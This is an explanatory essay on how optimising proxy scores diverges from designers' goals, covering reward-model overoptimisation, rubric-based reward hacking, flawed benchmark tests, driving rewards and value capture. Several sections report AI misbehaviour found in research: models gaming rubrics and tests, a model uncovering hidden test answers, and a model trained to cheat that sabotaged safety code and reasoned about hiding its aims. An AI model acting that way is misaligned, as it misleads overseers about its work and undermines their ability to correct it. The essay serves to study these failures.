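|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus well-being, graded | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, graded | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue of at least 7, yes or no | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue of at least 9.8, yes or no | 9.8 | 11.8 |

A graded objective that includes everything the designer values does no damage, so the damage comes from measuring revenue alone. Once she has settled for that measure, grading determines how far the system has reason to raise revenue. A graded revenue score rewards the system for every further point, including the last 0.4, which lowers well-being by 2.8 points. With a pass mark of 7, the system has no reason to continue past a stage where the added revenue is still worth the lost well-being, but a pass mark of 9.8 gives it reason to continue until the designer is worse off than at the start.

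The same is true of selection. Keeping every answer above a threshold is a pass-or-fail rule, and when the measure is poor, a stricter threshold can give worse results than a lax one. With the heavy-tailed error, accepting the top 17% of answers gave an average quality of 0.84, while accepting only the top 1% gave 0.21.

To use this, the designer needs some idea of where further optimisation stops helping. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that she can't find that point in advance, because it depends on how the error is distributed compared with the true goal, and if she could write down the true goal, she wouldn't need a proxy. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise, such as stopping training early with a margin for safety. They also consider it plausible that, without such a limit, further optimisation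 makes things worse by default. That claim is harder to support, because a designer who doesn't know how the error is distributed can't say that the bad case is the usual one. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents their catastrophic result, though a bound can misrepresent the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward treated all large losses alike.

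A limit doesn't have to be exact to help. In the recommendation example, any pass mark between 2.8 and 9.6 leaves the designer better off than she was at the start. If she instead rewards every extra point of revenue, the system will go past 9.6.

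## How far do scores and intentions diverge in current systems?

A designer can set a limit on optimisation more easily if she knows roughly where the score and true quality diverge. She could ask people to rate the model's answers throughout training and compare their ratings with the score. This takes many ratings because the model changes little between stages, so researchers often use a second, stronger model instead of people.

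### Past the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as true quality, and called it the "gold" score. They used this model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models as proxies on most of these choices. They then optimized for a proxy's score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

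With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ it is back to zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the original model's. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

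Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

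Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They model the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ better than a typical one. A KL budget of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is the same limit as for choosing among $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the designer has no information about the rest. If all of those answers are relevant to the question, then

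$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2M)\}}.$$

With 600 comparisons, the limit on the gain stops rising once the KL budget reaches about 7. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at a budget of about 13. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. A company can therefore postpone the peak by buying more comparisons, but each further gain needs far more data than the last. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they have not tested the rule on a model in training or with human preferences.

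### Checklists and the models that apply them

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how reliable rubric rewards are during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that an answer met.

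In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and another used a stronger and much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria on which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

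| Field and verifier | Verifier's agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

Even with 83% agreement, a large share of the credits can be mistaken, because most criteria are hard to meet and few credits are given. If a verifier credits 30 criteria out of 100 and is wrong about 10 of them, a third of the credits are false. By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel thought the model hadn't met about two thirds of the criteria it was newly rewarded for. The true share may be higher, because a criterion counted as rejected only if all three panel members rejected it.

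Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. If the criterion is "gives the dose and says how often to repeat it", a lenient verifier may accept the dose alone, and training then doesn't reward the model for adding how often to repeat it.

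Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the trained models on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors. Under the weak verifier, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it kept nearly all of its gain. Using a larger model did not help. When they repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again rose by about 25 percentage points.

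The training reward doesn't reveal this decline, because in every run it was highest at or near the last step. The researchers found a cheaper way to detect the decline than hiring the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a company could use it to decide when to stop training.

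### A correct verdict on the wrong list

A better verifier can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The three panel models compared medical answers from the strong-verifier run with answers from the same model before this training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

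Mahmoud and colleagues think that what the rubrics reward explains this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for what an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the correctness and omission criteria fell slightly. Its answers also became nearly three times as long.

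Listing ten facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The designer of the rubric for the feverish child can add a criterion against aspirin, but not one for every false statement a longer answer might contain. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of omitted attributes, though the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not train a model on rubrics that gave errors more weight to see whether the decline disappeared.

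The 78.4% figure also calls for caution. The researchers told even the judges who worked without a rubric to score conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is the researchers' own, and it counts against the kind of answer that the rubric encouraged.

The judges were also models. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts on single criteria with those of medical and science experts and found about as much agreement as experts have with one another. That check supports the figures for rejected credits, but it doesn't test the panel's overall preference for one answer over another. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once.

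### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. With a fixed rubric, a model can learn a habit, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, because the same criterion rewards it at every step. All the answers to one question were still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable.

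They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to provide a gold score on separate test questions. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
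| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The gold score still fell late in training with dropout, but by less than without it. In science, it fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

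Randomly omitting criteria works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and omitting each group as a unit.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The science model trained on the full rubric scored 67.5% at its peak, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. But finding the peak requires a gold judge or some other warning sign, so dropout is most useful to a designer who has neither. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences in medicine are less certain than the large ones in science.

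### Tests that reject correct programs

Unit tests avoid some of these problems because a program runs them and no judge has to interpret the answer. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model is given the faulty code and a description of the fault, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

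OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 separate runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests checked for details that the problem description never mentioned. Three experts had reviewed every problem in the benchmark when OpenAI put it together in 2024.

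The audited problems were not a random sample. A model is more likely to fail a problem whose tests are wrong, so the rate of faulty problems in the rest of the set is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, so about 16% of the whole set would be faulty even if the other 362 had no faults. Sunehag would call such tests incomplete, because some outputs that meet the goal don't pass.

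Flawed tests understate the ability of a model that solves a problem in its own way, and they can reward a model that has seen the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some problems, presumably because the projects' code was in its training data. A model that remembers the fix can pass a test that demands an unstated detail, while one that works out its own solution may fail, so a rising score partly measures memory.

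OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that set for similar flaws.

### How to count a model that cheats

A test can also pass work that it should reject, and the score then depends on how the evaluator treats that work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for programming tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Using its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In some cases, the model uncovered information about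 the hidden tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable for someone who wants honest work, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so this option is less neutral than it seems.

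METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

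### What else a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether learning to cheat on training tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. This matters because a company could discount an inflated score if that were the only effect of cheating. They gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected.

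The model also began to do harmful things that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims and appearing well-behaved. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks.

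Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied were both effective remedies. A stranger one was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Changing one line of the instructions to say this left the model cheating more than 99% of the time, but reduced its other misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with being a harmful agent, and that permission breaks this association.

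The researchers supplied the descriptions of cheating and selected the vulnerable tasks, so the 12% figure isn't an estimate for models in ordinary use. But the experiment does show that a flaw in a coding test can affect behaviour unrelated to the test. Researchers call the remedy inoculation prompting. A separate study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that longer training sometimes weakened its effect and that it may be hard to predict which instructions will work.

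### Graded and pass-or-fail rewards compared

In these cases, both graded rubrics and pass-or-fail tests diverged from the intended goals, but the tasks and models differed, so we can't tell from them which kind of scoring diverges more. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same task, once with each kind of reward. A few studies come close to this, and their results conflict.

*SWE-RL* (2025) trained a Llama model to repair software. Its graded reward was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's fix and a human programmer's. The researchers also trained a second version the same way, but with a pass-or-fail reward that gave 1 only when the two fixes matched exactly. The model with the graded reward became better at repairing code, while the average pass-or-fail reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

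This is to be expected when nearly every attempt scores 0. But exact match is an unusually strict test, since a working fix with a different variable name also scores 0. The result is therefore evidence against exact matching more than against pass-or-fail scoring in general. A reward based on running the repaired program would also be pass-or-fail, but it would accept many more correct fixes.

*Echo-N1* (2025) found the opposite when training models to hold empathetic conversations. A reward model estimated the probability that an answer was better than a reference answer. One version used that probability as the reward, and another used only a yes-or-no judgment of whether the answer was better. The model trained on the yes-or-no reward did better and began reward hacking later, probably because it gained nothing from raising its score further once its answer had beaten the reference. The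 pass mark on revenue limited the damage in the recommendation example in the same way.

He and colleagues' experiment on following instructions also favoured the all-or-nothing reward, but their final test was itself all-or-nothing.

A graded scale can also mislead a learner when one result is extremely bad. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained agents to earn a profit in simulated worlds, where a malformed command could end a run with a loss of about $65,000. Suppose one of four runs crashes in this way and the other three each earn a poor $10,000. If the training method compares each run with the average of the other three, each survivor scores

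$$10 - \frac{10 + 10 - 65}{3} = 25$$

thousand dollars above its rivals, so training encourages all three poor runs. If the reward is instead 1 for beating a reference profit of $50,000 and 0 otherwise, all four runs score 0 and training encourages none of them. The researchers compared the two rewards from the same starting points, but they also changed the training method, so they don't attribute the difference in results to the reward alone.

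Some developers choose pass-or-fail scoring for practical reasons. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards an answer only if retrieved evidence supports everything in it, partly to avoid designing a graded scale for factual accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons about training, recommends graded rewards when quality comes in degrees. It accepts pass-or-fail rewards for tasks that are themselves pass-or-fail, as long as the model already succeeds some of the time.

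A more decisive experiment would keep the model, the verifier and the training method fixed. One copy of the model would be trained on the share of criteria its answers met, the other only on whether its answers passed or failed, and people would rate the answers of both throughout training. No published study appears to have done this.

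## What does grading lose even when every measurement is correct?

Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car 1 point for each kilometre it drives and takes away 1,000 points for each crash, and her instruments record both correctly. A car that crashes once every 1,000 kilometres scores 0 on average, the same as a car that never leaves the garage. A car that crashes once every 1,100 kilometres scores higher than the one in the garage. The designer wanted the car to arrive without crashing, but her score lets extra distance make up for crashes.

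### The price of a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* turns this example into a test of published driving rewards. The test compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination, one that stays parked, and one that arrives. Nearly everyone would rank these outcomes in that order, from worst to best. The paper reviewed 19 publications, studied ten closely, and could estimate the scores for nine. Under seven of those nine rewards, a car scores more by crashing halfway than by staying parked. This happens whenever the points for progress exceed the penalty for crashing. On a 10-kilometre trip with 1 point per kilometre and a crash penalty of 3, the crashed car scores $5 - 3 = 2$ and the parked car scores 0.

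A reward can also rank the three outcomes correctly and still tolerate too many crashes. To find out how many, let $p$ be the probability of arriving at which the car does equally well by setting off and by staying parked. (The continuity axiom guarantees that there is one.) If $G$ is the total score for an outcome, then

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrived}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashed}).$$

For a trip of $L$ kilometres at 1 point each and a penalty of $C$, this becomes $0 = pL + (1-p)(L/2 - C)$, so

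$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C}{L} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of successful trips per crash. A successful trip covers $L$ kilometres and a crashed one covers $L/2$, so the car breaks even if it drives $C$ kilometres per crash, whatever the trip length. With a penalty of $C = 1{,}000$ and trips of 10 kilometres, it breaks even at 99.5 successful trips per crash, or 1,000 kilometres including the crashed trip.

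The paper compared the break-even distances with estimates for American drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often, and the paper roughly estimates that being drunk makes a crash 37 times as likely. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk driver of that age would score more by driving than by staying parked. Even under the most cautious reward, the car would have to crash 2,000 times as often as that driver for the two scores to be equal.

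One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. The break-even distance also doesn't predict how often a trained car would crash, because each crash still loses points, and a car scores more by avoiding one if doing so loses fewer points than the crash would. But if the car can't learn to drive well, it doesn't score more by staying parked.

A designer might keep the crash penalty low on purpose. The car crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it to stand still and never practise driving. The paper suggests starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. Either way, the designer must decide the true value separately from what helps the car learn.

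Letting a car trade safety for something else isn't always a mistake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* defends trade-offs between things that really matter. A penalty for fuel use counts against accelerating, even out of danger, but if the designer has set the weights correctly, it will hardly ever cause a collision. On ordinary roads, where some risk of crashing is unavoidable, the main fault in how these rewards treat crashes is that the penalty is far too small, and a larger one would correct it.

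For some requirements, no size of penalty is correct. If a father tells the car to take his daughter to school and nowhere else, he isn't agreeing to a detour if it earns enough extra fares. A designer who adds a penalty for detours to the score agrees to that trade on his behalf, because the car can then take a detour whenever the extra fares outweigh the penalty.

### When people treat a fine as a price

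People may also start to treat a rule as a price once someone attaches a number to it. The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini tested a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. According to the paper's 1998 draft, they recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced the fine for twelve. The number of late parents rose significantly, and it didn't fall when they removed the fine.

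One explanation is that the fine turned the extra care into something for sale and so crowded out the parents' sense of obligation. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), who returned to the study, describe this explanation as intuitively powerful. Gneezy and Rustichini instead emphasise what parents learned from the fine. The arrangement between parents and the centre had never specified what would happen to people who were often late. Parents may have learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

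The evidence is thinner than the study's fame suggests. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) that the original data were weekly averages for each centre. Averages can't show whether many parents became slightly less punctual or a few stopped trying. The result also depends on how the fine works. A French city that fined late parents did not see the increase in lateness found in Haifa. It had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, not by the cost of lateness. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income. As a last resort the city could exclude the child, so paying the fine did not guarantee that parents could keep coming late.

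The Haifa parents came late more often after a fine was introduced, but an agent that only maximises its score can't react that way. If a designer raises the penalty for lateness and changes nothing else, the agent's best policy will be late no more often than before. The study is therefore a poor guide to how a penalty will affect a trained car, which has always treated penalties as deductions from its score. It is more relevant to the company that runs the car, where a manager who would once have investigated every near miss may stop doing so when near misses become a small item in a quarterly total.

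### Keeping the limit outside the score

Constrained optimisation offers a way to avoid pricing a requirement. The designer scores what she wants more of and states separately what the agent may not exceed:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$, $K(\pi)$ is how often it crashes and $d$ is the limit on $K(\pi)$. A policy that exceeds the limit is ruled out, however high its score is.

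Suppose a robot taxi can drive in three styles, and the designer fixes the penalty at 100,000 points per crash. The last two columns give the taxi's average daily score when a kilometre earns 1 point and when it earns 3.

| Style | Kilometres per day | Crashes per 10,000 days | Score at 1 point per km | Score at 3 points per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200 | 1 | 190 | 590 |
| Normal | 300 | 3 | 270 | 870 |
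| Fast | 400 | 16 | 240 | 1,040 |

The normal style scores highest at the ordinary fare, but the fast style scores highest when fares triple. The taxi then crashes more than five times as often, although the roads and pedestrians haven't changed. With a limit of 3 crashes per 10,000 days, the taxi drives in the normal style at either fare. Pedestrians bear part of the extra risk and receive none of the fares. This weakens the argument an economist might make, that high fares justify some extra risk because they show how much passengers value the extra trips.

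Many methods for solving such problems still use a price internally. They subtract $\lambda$ points for each crash and adjust $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(K(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the taxi is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the table, the normal style beats the fast one only if a crash costs more than about 77,000 points at the ordinary fare, or 231,000 at the triple fare. A designer who fixes the price has to foresee changes in the fare, whereas one who fixes the limit can leave the method to find the new price.

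She still has to choose the limit, and a limit of 3 crashes per 10,000 days is no easier to justify than a penalty of 100,000 points. The limit also doesn't reward the taxi for being safer than the limit requires, just as the four-hour target didn't reward hospitals for seeing a patient in one hour instead of three. A limit on the average, like the taxi firm's fuel limit, allows some very bad days if enough good days offset them.

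It may be impossible to meet several limits at once. A taxi can always meet a limit on crashes by staying parked, but an ambulance may also have to reach 95% of patients within eight minutes. On an icy night, there may be no way to drive that meets both requirements, and then the constrained problem has no solution. A weighted score would still rank the options. A designer who uses limits has to decide which limit to relax and by how much, so she also needs a ranking for cases where she can't meet them all.

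### Requirements that belong together

A limit suits a requirement that doesn't depend on the others. Some requirements have value only in combination, like the right dose and the right medicine, but a weighted sum gives points for each one separately. This let the answer that recommended aspirin score highest on the rubric for the feverish child, because it earned points for everything else.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what happens when a model trains on such sums. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with long checklists, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the kind of score the model was trained to raise. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote to judge whether an answer makes the right decision for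 the patient, which weren't used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever," it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

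The reason is that the reward is a weighted sum. If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward rises by $w_i / \sum_j w_j$ for each unit of $p_i$, however hard the criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct judgement about whether the child needs a hospital, and the model can already write the reminder. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

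To fix this, they sorted each checklist into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only when the answer met everything in it. For the feverish child, suppose the danger signs, the dose and the warning against aspirin form one group with a weight of 2.9, and the follow-up advice and plain language form another with a weight of 1.0.

| Answer | What it gets wrong | Reward from a sum | Reward from groups |
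|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omits the danger signs | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| B | Omits follow-up advice and isn't in plain words | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| C | Recommends aspirin | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving. If it meets the criteria in a group independently, its expected reward from criterion $i$ in group $k$ rises at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j,$$

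where $W_k$ is the group's weight and the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Suppose the model gives the right dose 90% of the time and avoids aspirin 90% of the time, but lists the danger signs only 20% of the time. Under the sum, an improvement in the dose earns as much as an equal improvement in the danger signs. Under grouping, the danger signs earn $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the group's weight and the dose only $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so the model gains 4.5 times as much by working on its weakness.

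The researchers then trained the model under several rewards to find out what had caused the decline:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
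| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit within each | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |

A failure clause specifies an error, such as delaying urgent care, that voids a whole group of criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, and neither did making the critical criteria count for more. A strong penalty for departing from the original model restored most of the appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning. Every reward that no longer scored each criterion separately recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more.

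This is good evidence that the sum did part of the damage, but it isn't an argument for pass-or-fail scoring. Partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single mark from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist, so the researchers don't claim that strict grouping is the better rule. Strictness also makes reward rarer. When the whole checklist was one group, about two thirds of the sets of attempts that the training compared had identical scores and gave no signal.

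Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. The new experiments also support that explanation. When the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, asking the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under the rewritten groups. Some improvement was likely because the added criterion resembles what the doctors' criteria check. Still, adding the criterion and replacing the sum seem to have helped by similar amounts, and the two changes together recovered only about 60% of the loss.

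The repaired model's answers are still less appropriate than the untrained model's. Its reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still increases the reward, and its answers average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether the repaired model was better than the untrained one. A language model scored both coverage and appropriateness. Overall, its agreement with doctors was close to the doctors' agreement with one another, but it was weaker on complex responses. The judge used in training also made mistakes, so this was not a test with perfect measurement, though the incentive to collect easy points would exist even if every verdict were correct.

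The sum did less harm outside medicine. On separate criteria that apply to any subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### What happens to the reasons

Grouping would have separated answers A and B, which had opposite faults but each scored 0.74. A doctor who read them could have told the model that A fails to say when to call an ambulance and that B uses words the mother won't understand. The judge had recorded which criteria each answer failed, but adding the results into one score discarded this information before training could use it.

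Sociologists call comparing different things on a common scale "commensuration". They study it as a form of power as well as a technique, because the scale determines which differences matter, and people may have a lot at stake in insisting that something doesn't belong on it. The trustee who couldn't rank a hospice against a concert hall might have said that one relieves pain and the other brings a town together. Giving each a number makes the choice easy to explain to an auditor, but the numbers don't show the auditor what each one does for people.

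In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how a score can then come to dominate the reasoning of people who live with it. They have values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often a number. Value capture occurs when that version dominates their reasoning without being adapted to their own situation.

Nguyen opens with a couple on holiday in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera with their friend because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their step goals. Their wristbands may have counted every step correctly. But nothing measured art or friendship, so the step count, the one clear number they had, outweighed everything else.

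People can use a number without letting it replace the value it stands for. Nguyen describes someone who counts steps for a few months and then asks whether he feels better and moves more easily. If he doesn't, he drops the step count or adds another goal. He treats the count as a proxy and judges it by his fuller idea of health. Another person may let the number replace her value in practice but still describe the value in the old terms. For example, an academic may still say that she cares about truth but judge each of her papers by its citations.

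Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as legal research or service to poor communities, and applicants had to think about which mission they wanted. Afterwards, a school that kept to an unusual mission lost places in the rankings, and then donations and applicants. Administrators could respond to that pressure without changing their values, but most students seemed to care about a school's rank for its own sake.

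Nguyen doubts that choosing better metrics would be enough, because an institution needs numbers that mean the same thing everywhere and that nobody adjusts locally, and those features make them a bad fit for particular people. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). England once measured land in hides, a hide being enough to support an average family. A hide was therefore larger in poor country than in a fertile valley, and only local people could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official but doesn't show whether a family can live on it.

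Value capture is sometimes worthwhile. People often buy a step counter because they want a push to walk more, and it does seem to work. Nguyen accepts this, and compares capture to buying clothes off the rack, which is quick and convenient, though the clothes aren't cut to fit. He doesn't object to getting values from other people, as long as one can adapt them afterwards. His argument is strongest where people differ in what suits them, as they do in exercise and education. It is weaker for a dose of medicine, because patients often need a standard that nobody adjusts to taste.

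If a robot starts with no values and learns only from reward, a score has nothing to capture. Whatever the score omits was missing from the moment the designer wrote the score. A language model is a less clear case. Before the medical training, it had learned from the writing of people who weigh many things at once, and its short answers often gave the right decision. Training on the sum replaced that with a tendency to collect points. This looks like Nguyen's third part, but calling it value capture requires evidence that the model had values in the first place, and a change in its answers is not enough to show that.

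The idea applies more directly to the people who build and choose these systems. Designers prevent the agent from changing its own score, so someone else has to check periodically whether the score still serves its purpose. A team that watched only coverage would have seen the medical model improve and might have released it. If the team has come to treat coverage as the goal, nobody will review that measure the way Nguyen's careful step-counter reviews his own.

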